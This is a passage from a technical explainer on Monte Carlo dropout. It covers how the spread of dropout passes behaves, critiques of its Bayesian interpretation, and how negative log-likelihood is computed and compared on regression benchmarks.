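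The identity also depends on two conventions. Many software packages minimise the mean squared error without the factor of ½ used above, and Gal notes that the 2 in the identity then disappears. The identity also assumes that the surviving units are not rescaled during training. PyTorch rescales them, so its stored weights are $p$ times the entries of $M$, and the same derivation gives $\tau = l^2/(2pN\lambda)$. At a dropout rate of 0.5, using the formula for the wrong rescaling convention makes the noise variance wrong by a factor of four.

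### What determines the spread

Dropout on the last hidden layer alone is simple enough to check the argument exactly. Let $h_k$ be the value of unit $k$ in that layer and $w_k$ the weight that connects it to the output. With the usual rescaling, the output of a pass is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{k} \frac{z_k}{1-r}\,w_k h_k$$

where $b$ is a constant called the bias. Each $z_k$ is 1 with probability $1-r$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $r(1-r)$. Dividing $z_k$ by $1-r$ divides the variance by $(1-r)^2$. The masks are independent from unit to unit, so the variances add up, and over many passes the spread approaches

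$$s^2 = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_{k}(w_k h_k)^2$$

The formula matches the earlier example with contributions of 3, 1, −2 and 4. Their squares add up to 30, and at a rate of 0.5 the factor in front is 1, so the variance is 30, the same value that going through all 16 masks gave.

The formula does not include the number of training examples. More data can change the weights and activations, but these must stay large enough to produce the right output. If 500 units contribute equally to an output of 10, each contributes 0.02, and at a dropout rate of 0.2 the spread is 0.25 × 500 × 0.0004 = 0.05. The spread is the same whether the network learned the value 10 from a hundred examples or a million. With 1,000 equal units, it would be half as large. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 with the same weights would quadruple the spread.

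Training does penalize the spread between passes. The expected squared error under a random mask is the squared error of the mean plus the spread, so a network can reduce its loss by making its output depend on more units. But both terms grow in proportion to the number of examples, so their relative weight stays the same as data accumulate.

### Osband's objection

A posterior should narrow as evidence comes in. Ian Osband objected in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) that the distribution produced by dropout at a fixed rate does not narrow this way. "Risk" and "uncertainty" in the title correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

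In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) corrected an imprecision in Osband's calculation of the best weights and extended the analysis. They trained a single layer of 500 units to predict one number from 3,200 noisy values that averaged 10, then ran a million passes.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the noise | Spread in theory | Spread measured |
|---|---|---|---|
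| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

The variance of an average of 3,200 values is about 0.0003 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and about 0.03 when it is 10. Epistemic uncertainty about the mean should therefore differ by a factor of 100 between the two datasets, but at each dropout rate the measured spread differs by less than a third. Uneven weights probably explain why the measured values are somewhat above the theoretical ones, because for a given total the sum of squares is smallest when all contributions are equal. With a million passes, the random choice of masks cannot explain the gap.

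Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in small networks with several nonlinear layers. On noisy data with the same average at every input, the predictions of a network without an output bias had a constant spread that depended on the dropout rate. With an output bias, the network set all its weights to zero and stored the average in the bias, so its predictions had no spread. The spread also grew with the size of the predicted value, even on data with no noise. They suggest keeping dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since later nonlinear layers can weaken the dependence of spread on predicted value.

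Gal's thesis supports the objection for fixed dropout rates. *Deep Insights* compares dropout with the exact posterior in linear regression, where both have formulas. Suppose the model has one weight with a true value of 2, the input is always 1 and the noise variance is 1. After 10,000 examples, the exact posterior variance of the weight is about 0.0001. Dropout with $p = 0.9$ gives a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36, and more data will not reduce it. If training also optimises $p$, however, the best value tends to 1 as data accumulate, so the effect of dropout disappears and the distribution shrinks to a point, as the exact posterior does.

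The objection matters most when a program learns by acting. An agent that uses Thompson sampling with a fixed dropout rate keeps exploring actions it has already tried thousands of times. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue that many of the most popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to sequential decisions. They propose an ensemble in which each network includes a random component that training never changes.

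The spread could still be informative in another way. The activations $h_k$ depend on the input, so even with a fixed amount of data, the spread can be larger for some inputs than for others. However, the formula does not guarantee that the spread rises in gaps between the training data. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) examines this question.

### Tuning or learning the rate

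The simplest reply to Osband is to fit the dropout rate. Gal says in a footnote to the derivation that well-calibrated estimates require optimising the rate as well as the weights, for example by trying several values on held-out data. If the weights stay the same, someone who collects ten times as much data and wants the last-layer variance to fall in proportion would have to lower a rate of 0.1 to about 0.011.

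Each dropout rate tried takes a separate training run, and if every layer has its own rate, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) therefore learns the rates along with the weights. It describes a fixed rate as a "degeneracy", because the model can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data.

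Their method restores the part of the KL term that ordinary dropout can ignore. For a layer with $K$ units to drop, it is $-K\,H(r)$, where

$$H(r) = -r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$$

This entropy is largest at $r = 0.5$, so the term pushes the rate towards 0.5, and more strongly in wide layers. Dropout makes the fit worse, so fitting the data pushes the rate down. With more examples, this effect outweighs the entropy and the rate should fall towards zero.

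Training also cannot adjust the dropout rate directly, because it works by following the slope of the loss, and a switch that turns a unit on or off has no slope. Concrete Dropout replaces the switch with a random value between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to either end and changes smoothly with the rate.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points from the line $y = 2x + 8$ with a noise standard deviation of 1. As the number of points rose from 10 to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. The learned rates fell only from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, which divides the factor $r/(1-r)$ in the last-layer formula by between 1.5 and 4. With a thousand times more data, exact inference for a straight-line fit would divide the posterior variance by about a thousand, far more than the change in rates alone would.

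On MNIST, the learned dropout rates in the first two layers fell to zero with more data, while those in the later layers changed relatively little. Accuracy was 98.6%, the same as with hand-tuned rates. When an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, the dropout rates and the epistemic uncertainty both fell as it gathered experience. Its reward matched that of an agent with a fixed rate of 0.1.

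After a final adjustment of the noise variance, Concrete Dropout had a better NLL than hand-tuned dropout on four of nine regression benchmarks and a worse one on five, though one of those five differences was negligible. Before that adjustment, it was worse on eight. Its clearest advantage is that it avoids the search over dropout rates, which can save weeks of training for a large vision model.

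*Deep Insights* had already found that the variational objective can be a poor guide for choosing the dropout rate. In tests with noise precisions of 20 and 50, rates that scored well on the objective also gave good predictions on test data. At a precision of 10, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout, but predictions were better without dropout. With a thousand times more data, the objective again matched predictive performance. One explanation Gal considers is that the rate may be part of the model rather than part of the approximation to its posterior. Comparing rates would then mean comparing different models, and the objective would not measure which approximation is closest.

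Many users still choose the dropout rate by hand, although there are other ways to set it, such as the one in *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021). The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes the rate in MC dropout as a fixed value that the user chooses, not a fitted parameter. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues sample masks at the rate used in training and label the resulting variance epistemic.

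*Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) cites the Bayesian argument but sets the rate to 12.5% because that value gave the highest accuracy when combined with a suitable weight decay. Accuracy peaked over rates from 8% to 18%. With the same weights, the last-layer spread at 18% is about 2.5 times that at 8%. Choosing the rate by accuracy can therefore leave the size of the uncertainty largely undetermined.

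### Is the approximation Bayesian?

Even with a well-chosen rate, critics dispute that the masks approximate a posterior. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, point out that dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask. They fitted a curve made of ten overlapping bumps with known heights, for which the exact posterior is a normal distribution. Dropout gave 1,024 possible curves, none of them the true one, so it assigned the true curve zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout approximation was infinite, compared with about 0.8 to 4.2 for normal approximations.

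That test is very strict. Any finite collection of networks fails it, including a deep ensemble, yet a collection can predict well without containing the exact weights. Two of their other points bear more directly on the spread. Dropout always produces many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has only one. The positions of these peaks come from zeroing some of the fitted weights, so they do not reflect what the data leave uncertain. The user also controls the width through the dropout rate. Keeping every unit gives a single best-fit network, and dropping every unit puts all the probability at zero.

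Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest that dropout instead changes the model. Each weight gets an on/off switch with a fixed prior probability of being on. Training finds one best value for each weight but never updates the switch probabilities, and test-time sampling draws the switches from their prior. This explains why the spread fails to shrink, since the passes vary according to a distribution that does not depend on the data. *Deep Insights* offers a partial defence, because under a prior that allows weights to be exactly zero, the best approximate posterior has a form close to dropout's. The probabilities in a true posterior, however, would still depend on the data.

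A related dispute concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by random numbers centred on 1 instead of turning them off. Its Bayesian interpretation used a prior proportional to $1/|w|$ for each weight. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, proved that this prior generally gives no valid posterior. The area under $1/|w|$ near zero is infinite. If the data do not rule out a weight of zero, multiplying by the likelihood leaves the area infinite, and no constant can rescale it to 1. Without a posterior to approximate, the method is penalised maximum likelihood, which finds a good fit subject to a penalty. It may predict well, but its uncertainty estimates lose their usual meaning.

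Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found that cutting off the prior at very small and very large weights does not fix it. In a one-weight example, the posterior mean could tend to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the cut-offs moved outwards.

The 2018 paper also describes a different problem with standard on/off dropout. The posterior exists, but dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of points, to which a continuous prior gives zero probability. The KL divergence in Gal and Ghahramani's objective is therefore undefined. They had dealt with this by replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution. The KL term then contains a constant that grows without limit as the width shrinks, but they argued that the finite precision of a computer keeps it finite. Gal's thesis offers an alternative, a prior restricted to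 a finite set of values.

Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same training objective once the growing constant is subtracted. The quantity that replaces the KL term, which they call the quasi-KL divergence, makes the derivation of weight decay rigorous, so the objective still matches ordinary dropout training. However, the new objective lacks the usual guarantee that makes variational objectives useful for choosing a prior. They suggest this is one reason users have to find settings such as the length-scale by trial and error. Ghahramani, who co-wrote the original argument, is an author of both critiques.

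### An ensemble with shared weights

Dropout also has an older interpretation that needs no posterior, in which each pass samples one thinned network from a huge ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that others had already presented the predictive mean as model averaging, and they say their derivation also justifies the variance.

The ensemble view gives a simple reason to average. For any set of passes and any true value $y$,

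$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t-y)^2 = (\bar{y}-y)^2 + s^2$$

The five passes from the earlier example have a mean of 2.1 and a spread of 0.04. If the true value is 2.5, their average squared error is 0.20, while the squared error of their mean is 0.16. The difference always equals the spread, whatever the masks represent. The mean may not be more accurate than a single pass with dropout off, because that pass is not one of the five.

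The identity does not make the spread an estimate of the error. If the true value were 5, the squared error of the mean would be 8.41 and the spread would still be 0.04. Disagreement between members indicates that the model does not know the answer only if the members can differ where the data do not determine the answer and agree where the data do.

The networks in a deep ensemble come closer to meeting that condition. They train separately, and nothing forces them to disagree when there is enough data to determine the function. The members of a dropout ensemble train together and share their weights. At a dropout rate of 0.5, any two of them share on average half their active units, so they can easily make the same mistake. They also continue to differ when there is enough data to determine the function, because each pass still removes about half the units.

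## What does negative log-likelihood measure, and how is it computed from the passes?

The Bayesian argument doesn't establish that the spread is the right size, so researchers test the predictions against known answers. They usually use the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability or density at the true answer.

Computing the NLL requires the true answer, so it is used to evaluate a model on labelled data, whereas the variance can also be computed for a new input whose answer is unknown. For example, a hospital can compute the variance for a patient it is treating today, but it needs the patient's recorded outcome to compute the NLL. A language model can compute the NLL of text it has just generated, but this measures how probable the text was under the model, not whether it is correct.

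The NLL of a single example depends heavily on chance, so researchers average it over test examples held out from training. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) treats this average as an estimate of the expected NLL on new data from the same source. The average's 95% margin of error is about twice the standard deviation of the individual NLLs, divided by the square root of the number of examples. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and 1,000 examples, the margin is about 0.09.

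### Scoring class probabilities

For a classifier, let $\bar{p}_n$ be the mean probability, over the passes, of the true class of example $n$. The NLL over $N$ examples is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\bar{p}_n$$

With natural logarithms, a true class with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, one with 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with 0.01 contributes 4.61. A probability of 1 contributes nothing, and a probability of 0 makes the NLL infinite.

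A few confident mistakes can dominate the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) even when the error rate is low, as *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Suppose a classifier gets 99 of 100 images right, each with a probability of 0.99, and gives the true class of the last image a probability of one in a million. The average NLL is 0.15, and the single mistake accounts for 93% of it.

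For a classifier, the NLL depends only on the probability given to the true class. If a photograph shows a dog and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, the NLL is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "wolf" or to "teapot". Statisticians call such a score local. Some prefer scores that also reward probability placed on outcomes close to the true one. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, which improves when the forecast puts more probability near the true value.

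### The two parts of the Gaussian formula

In regression, the simplest approach treats the prediction as a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\bar{y}$ and variance $v$. If the true value is $y$, the NLL is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi v) + \frac{(y-\bar{y})^2}{2v}$$

The logarithmic term grows with the variance, so a model cannot get a good score just by making every prediction very wide. The other term, the squared error divided by twice the variance, becomes large when the error is large relative to the stated variance, so overconfidence also worsens the score.

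This NLL can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A Gaussian with a variance of 0.13 has a density of about 1.11 at its centre, which gives an NLL of −0.10. The NLL also depends on the units of the data. Converting a dataset from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and adds 4.6 to the NLL, although the predictions are the same.

Suppose the model must use one variance for all inputs, and its mean squared error is $E$. Its average NLL is then

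$$\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi v) + \frac{E}{2v}$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $v$ is $(v-E)/(2v^2)$, which is negative when $v$ is below $E$ and positive when $v$ is above it. The constant variance that minimizes the NLL is therefore the mean squared error, $E$. Underestimating this variance raises the NLL more than overestimating it by the same factor. A variance ten times too small adds 3.3 to the NLL, while one ten times too large adds 0.7.

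With the best constant variance, the average NLL is $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi E)+\frac{1}{2}$, where $E$ is the mean squared error. If each model uses its own best constant, models therefore rank in the same order by NLL as by RMSE. Only a variance that differs between inputs can lower the NLL further. Suppose the squared error averages 0.01 on half the inputs and 0.25 on the other half. A constant variance of 0.13, the overall average, gives an NLL of 0.40. Using a variance of 0.01 on the first half and 0.25 on the second reduces it to −0.08.

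Networks can learn such variances by minimising the Gaussian NLL during training, as in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). But a network that fits a training point exactly can lower its NLL without limit by shrinking the variance there towards zero. Lakshminarayanan et al. add a small minimum variance, such as $10^{-6}$, for numerical stability.

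### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating something other than their true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Their scores are rewards, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use penalties, so lower is better, as with the NLL.

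The proof that the NLL is strictly proper is short. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ and $p_k$ the stated one. The expected NLL is $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$, and honest probabilities would give $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$. The extra cost of stating $p$ is

$$\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} = -\sum_k q_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}-1\right) = 1-\sum_k p_k \;\ge\; 0$$

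where the sums run over the classes that can occur. The first inequality holds because $\log u$ is never larger than $u-1$, and the two are equal only at $u=1$. The extra cost is therefore zero only if $p$ and $q$ are the same. It is also the KL divergence from the true distribution to the stated one. For densities, integrals replace the sums.

If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected NLL of 0.61. The expected NLL is 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, 0.76 for 90% and infinite for 100%. On a single rainy day, the 90% forecast still scores better than the 70% forecast, because forecasting the true probability minimizes the expected NLL, not the NLL of every outcome.

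Some natural alternatives fail this test. One rewards a forecaster with the probability they gave to the outcome, rather than its logarithm. If the chance of rain is 70%, the expected reward for forecasting rain with probability $p$ is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1$. Gneiting and Raftery also reject a criterion that adds the squared error to the stated variance. Under this criterion, which looks like a simpler version of the Gaussian NLL, a forecaster always does best by stating a variance of zero.

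The NLL measures both calibration and sharpness, meaning how concentrated the predictions are. The calibrated forecaster from the earlier example, who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, has an NLL of 0.61. Another forecaster, who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, is also perfectly calibrated but has an NLL of 0.33.

### Combining the passes

MC dropout gives $T$ predictions for each input, and the NLL scores them as one distribution. The most direct way is to average the probabilities or densities that the passes give to the true answer and then take the logarithm. If $\ell_t$ is the log-density from pass $t$, then

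$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\exp(\ell_t)\right), \qquad \ell_t = -\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{(y-\hat{y}_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The expression after the minus sign is a log-mean-exp. Gal and Ghahramani give the same formula with the opposite sign, as a log-likelihood. If the network predicts a noise variance in each pass, $\sigma_t^2$ replaces $\sigma^2$.

Computing the exponentials directly can fail. If every $\ell_t$ is around −800, each exponential rounds to zero in standard double precision, and the computed NLL is infinite. Software avoids this by subtracting the largest $\ell_t$ from all of them before taking exponentials and adding it back after taking the logarithm.

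The five passes in the earlier example returned 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.0 and 2.2, with a noise variance of 0.09. If the true value is 2.7, its densities under these passes are 0.180, 0.015, 0.807, 0.087 and 0.332. Their average is 0.284, so the NLL is $-\log 0.284 = 1.26$. The table compares this mixture of passes with other ways to score the same outputs, and includes a case where the true value equals the predictive mean.

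| What the NLL scores | True value 2.7 | True value 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the five passes | 1.26 | −0.09 |
| One Gaussian with the predictive variance, 0.13 | 1.28 | −0.10 |
| One Gaussian with the noise variance alone, 0.09 | 1.71 | −0.29 |
| One Gaussian with the spread alone, 0.04 | 3.81 | −0.69 |
| Each pass separately, then averaged | 1.94 | −0.06 |

All three single Gaussians are centred on the predictive mean of 2.1. Adding the spread to the noise variance improves the NLL from 1.71 to 1.28 when the true value is 2.7, but worsens it from −0.29 to −0.10 when the mean is exactly right. The two variances give the same NLL when the error is about 0.33.

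The spread can therefore improve the NLL only if errors are often larger than noise alone would produce. Even then, the gain may be small. If squared errors on inputs like this one average 0.13, matching the predicted variance, including the spread lowers the NLL by about 0.04 on average. When most of the predictive variance is noise, a model can have a good NLL even if its spread is poor.

Using only the spread of the passes as the variance gives a poor NLL of 2.7 because it leaves out the noise. If all the passes gave the same wrong value, the variance would be zero and the NLL would be infinite. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrate the problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. The variance between the predictions of five networks trained on squared error was a worse estimate of the uncertainty than a variance learned by minimising the NLL.

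### Why the mixture beats the average pass

The mixture's NLL is never higher than the average of the individual passes' NLLs. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm is concave. Negating both sides reverses the inequality. For example, if two passes give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an NLL of 0.69. The individual NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20.

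The guarantee holds only relative to the average pass, so a single pass can still have a lower NLL than the mixture. With a true value of 2.7, the pass that returned 2.4 has an NLL of 0.21, much lower than the mixture's 1.26, but no one could have picked out that pass without knowing the true value.

The right procedure is to average the densities across passes before taking the logarithm, which gives an NLL of 1.26 in the example. A user who leaves dropout on, records the usual loss in each pass and averages the losses gets 1.94 instead. This is the average of the separate NLLs, which dropout training minimises.

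### A mixture or a single Gaussian

In the example, the mixture and the matched Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance, have almost equal NLLs because the passes lie close together relative to the noise. The NLLs can differ much more when the passes are far apart. Suppose half the passes return 1.0 and half return 3.2, again with a noise variance of 0.09. The mixture has two narrow peaks, while the matched Gaussian has one broad peak with a variance of 1.30. If the true value is 1.0, the mixture's NLL is 0.41 and the Gaussian's is 1.52. If the true value is 2.1, midway between the mixture's peaks, the mixture's NLL is 6.44 and the Gaussian's is 1.05.

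In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016), Krüger, Lerch and colleagues studied the same choice for Bayesian forecasts in general. In their simulations they knew the exact predictive distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The mixture came very close to this distribution. With 50 draws, it had a better logarithmic score than a smoothed density estimated from 20,000 simulated outcomes. The matched Gaussian kept a fixed error however many draws it used, because the exact distribution was not Gaussian.

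Krüger and colleagues note that scoring the matched Gaussian amounts to using a different rule, the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends only on the predicted mean and variance. This score is proper but not strictly proper, so no forecast can score better on average than the true distribution, but one with the right mean and variance and the wrong shape can score equally well. This may be acceptable for someone who wants to test only the mean and variance.

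A mixture helps only if the individual passes capture the shape of the true distribution. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, trained a deep ensemble on data where each input had two equally likely groups of answers. The ensemble's matched Gaussian had an NLL of 0.81, compared with −0.79 for the true distribution. Each network could output only one Gaussian and predicted the average of the two groups with a wide variance, so mixing the five networks would probably not have recovered the two groups.

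### Too few passes make the NLL look worse

Jensen's inequality also makes the NLL estimated from a finite number of passes too high on average. The average density from $T$ passes is an unbiased estimate of the average over all masks, but its logarithm is too low on average. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) makes this argument for unbiased estimates of any positive quantity. It also shows that large underestimates of the NLL are rare. The chance that the estimate is more than $b$ below the true value is at most $e^{-b}$, or 5% for $b=3$.

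Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived the size of the bias for independent predictions. If the probability of the true class has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$ across passes, the expected NLL is approximately

$$-\log\mu + \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{\sigma_p^2}{2\mu^2}$$

If the probabilities have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across passes, the bias is about 0.02 for ten passes and 0.002 for a hundred. The same formula applies to densities. In the five-pass example, it gives a bias of roughly 0.1 when the true value is 2.7, which is several times the difference between the mixture and the matched Gaussian. When the true value is 2.1, the bias is below 0.01 because the densities at that value are similar across passes.

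The approximation is poor when only a few masks give the true answer much probability. Suppose 1% of masks give it a probability of 1 and the others give it 0.0001. Averaging the probability over all masks gives an NLL of 4.6. Ten passes usually miss the rare masks, so the estimated NLL averages 8.5.

Lobacheva and colleagues tested their formula on deep ensembles of image classifiers. The NLL followed a curve of the predicted form even for small ensembles, though it fell slightly more slowly than $1/T$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results on ImageNet fit the same pattern. One network had an NLL of 0.959, five had 0.809 and ten had 0.789. Fitting $c+b/T$ to the values for one and ten networks gives 0.808 for five.

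Whether this counts as a bias depends on how many passes the system will use. If a product will always use ten passes, the ten-pass NLL is the right measure of its performance. It is too high only as an estimate of what unlimited passes would achieve. A comparison between two dropout rates should use the same large number of passes for both, because using few passes raises the NLL more for the rate whose passes disagree more.

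### Which version papers report

For classification, the usual negative log-likelihood calculation averages the predicted probabilities before taking the logarithm. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do this for ensembles, and *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same average for repeated stochastic passes.

For regression, papers use different formulas for NLL. Gal and Ghahramani use the mixture and report log-likelihoods, where higher is better, so their −2.46 on a dataset of Boston house prices is an NLL of 2.46. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with the matched Gaussian because it makes quantiles and probabilities easier to compute. Their results table lists their NLL of 2.41 for the Boston data next to Gal and Ghahramani's 2.46, but the two numbers come from different formulas, and the gap of 0.05 is small enough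 for the choice of formula to matter.

Papers also differ in whether they sum or average the NLL over the test set. Some software leaves out the constant $\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$, about 0.92, which doesn't affect training. PyTorch's Gaussian NLL loss omits it by default, so its output is about 0.92 lower than the values in the table above.

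## Does a better negative log-likelihood mean better uncertainty?

A lower NLL means that the predictive distribution as a whole fits the test data better. The improvement can come from a more accurate centre, a better width or both, so the score alone does not show that the uncertainty estimates improved. The regression benchmark that made NLL the standard score for MC dropout contains examples.

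### The regression benchmark

Hernández-Lobato and Adams assembled the benchmark in 2015 to test another approximate Bayesian method, probabilistic backpropagation. It contains ten public datasets, ranging from 308 measurements of yacht hulls to 515,345 songs. Gal and Ghahramani followed the same design. On most datasets, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, repeated this on 20 random splits into training and test data, and averaged the scores. They chose the noise variance with the best log-likelihood on validation data and used low dropout rates, 0.05 or 0.005, because the networks were small. MC dropout had a better NLL than probabilistic backpropagation on all ten datasets and an equal or better RMSE on nine.

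Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then ran deep ensembles of five networks on the same datasets. Their networks predicted a separate noise variance for each input, while Gal and Ghahramani used one constant per dataset. The table gives three of the results. The last column is the NLL that a Gaussian with the best constant variance would get at the same RMSE, calculated as $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi E)+\frac{1}{2}$. These values are approximate because the published RMSEs are averages over splits.

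| Dataset | Method | RMSE | NLL | NLL with the best constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | MC dropout | 2.97 | 2.46 | 2.51 |
| Boston house prices | Deep ensemble | 3.28 | 2.41 | 2.61 |
| Energy (heating needs of buildings) | MC dropout | 1.66 | 1.99 | 1.93 |
| Energy (heating needs of buildings) | Deep ensemble | 2.09 | 1.38 | 2.16 |
| Protein structure | MC dropout | 4.36 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
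| Protein structure | Deep ensemble | 4.71 | 2.83 | 2.97 |

On the Energy dataset, the deep ensemble had a worse RMSE than MC dropout but a much better NLL. With a constant variance its NLL would have been about 2.16, so its advantage came from variances that differed between inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues think their RMSE was worse because they trained on NLL instead of squared error. The Gaussian NLL divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so errors count for less in training where the predicted variance is large.

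The NLL of MC dropout is close to the constant-variance value in all three rows. It is also within 0.07 of that value for all eight datasets whose published RMSEs have enough digits for the calculation. The RMSE therefore accounts for nearly all of the score, and these results are little evidence of whether the spread was larger where the errors were larger. At such low dropout rates, the spread is probably small compared with the noise variance.

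Some evidence suggests that a better NLL can reflect better uncertainty. When Gal and Ghahramani repeated the Boston experiment with a dropout rate of zero, the RMSE rose to 3.07 and the NLL to 2.59. The change in RMSE accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.13 difference in NLL. The rest may come from the spread of the predictions, but the standard error of the NLL was 0.06, so one dataset is not enough to tell.

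In the benchmark, the deep ensembles differed from MC dropout both in using independently trained networks and in learning the noise, so the gap of 0.61 on Energy does not show how much each difference contributed.

The error bars on these scores can also mislead. In October 2016, Gal and Ghahramani corrected their standard errors, which had been 4.5 times too large; the one for the Boston RMSE fell from 0.85 to 0.19. The old figures were probably standard deviations across the 20 splits, since 4.5 is close to the square root of 20. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' table still has the old figures, which make some clear differences look like ties. On the concrete strength dataset, it gives an RMSE of 5.23 ± 0.53 for MC dropout and 6.03 ± 0.58 for deep ensembles. If both errors need the same correction, the gap is more than four standard errors.

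### Longer training changes the ranking

The original benchmark used short training runs so that researchers could also compare speed. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that two later papers had trained their own methods to convergence but compared them with baselines from the short runs, in one case MC dropout. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore retrained the dropout networks for 4,000 epochs, where an epoch is one run through the training data. In a further experiment they also tuned the dropout rate and noise variance on validation data. Gal and Ghahramani had separately added results for a longer-trained network with a second hidden layer. The results for Energy were:

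| MC dropout network | RMSE | NLL | NLL with the best constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.66 | 1.99 | 1.93 |
| 4,000 epochs | 1.08 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| 4,000 epochs, tuned | 0.54 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| Longer training, two hidden layers | 0.47 | 1.48 | 0.66 |

The tuned network's NLL of 1.21 is better than the deep ensemble's 1.38, but the ensemble's networks trained for only 40 epochs, so this comparison is unfair to the ensemble instead. Against methods that had also trained to convergence, MC dropout had the best NLL on Boston, Concrete and a dataset of wine ratings. On Energy, however, two of the newer methods still had better NLLs, of 1.01 and 1.06.

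All three later networks in the table have a better NLL than the original, but they are further from what a well-chosen constant variance would achieve. The two-layer network is the easiest to explain, because Gal and Ghahramani appear to have kept the noise variance they chose for the original network. A variance of $1.66^2$, or about 2.76, with an RMSE of 0.47 gives an NLL of 1.47, almost exactly the published 1.48. The mean squared error had fallen to 0.22, so the stated variance was about 12 times too large and the error bars were about 3.5 times too wide. The NLL still improved by 0.51 because the predictions were much more accurate.

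A constant variance about five times too large would produce the tuned network's gap of 0.41, and so would one about a third of the right size. The first error makes the model too cautious and the second makes it overconfident, but the NLL is the same for both.

Researchers still use these datasets. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) uses six of them and reports RMSE, NLL and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Reporting RMSE alongside NLL at least lets readers do the calculation above.

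### A worse posterior can score better

Papers on approximate Bayesian methods often treat a better NLL as a sign of a better approximation to the posterior. Deshpande and colleagues tested this assumption with linear regression, where they could compute the exact posterior.

One experiment used 100 points scattered around a line with a slope of 1, with noise that grew from left to right. The fitted model wrongly assumed a constant noise variance of 1, which was too small for most of the data. Its exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. Approximations to this posterior with larger and larger variances were then scored on 10,000 test points, and NLL improved as the approximations widened. The best-scoring one put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, which includes zero, so a researcher who chose it would no longer conclude that the two variables were related.

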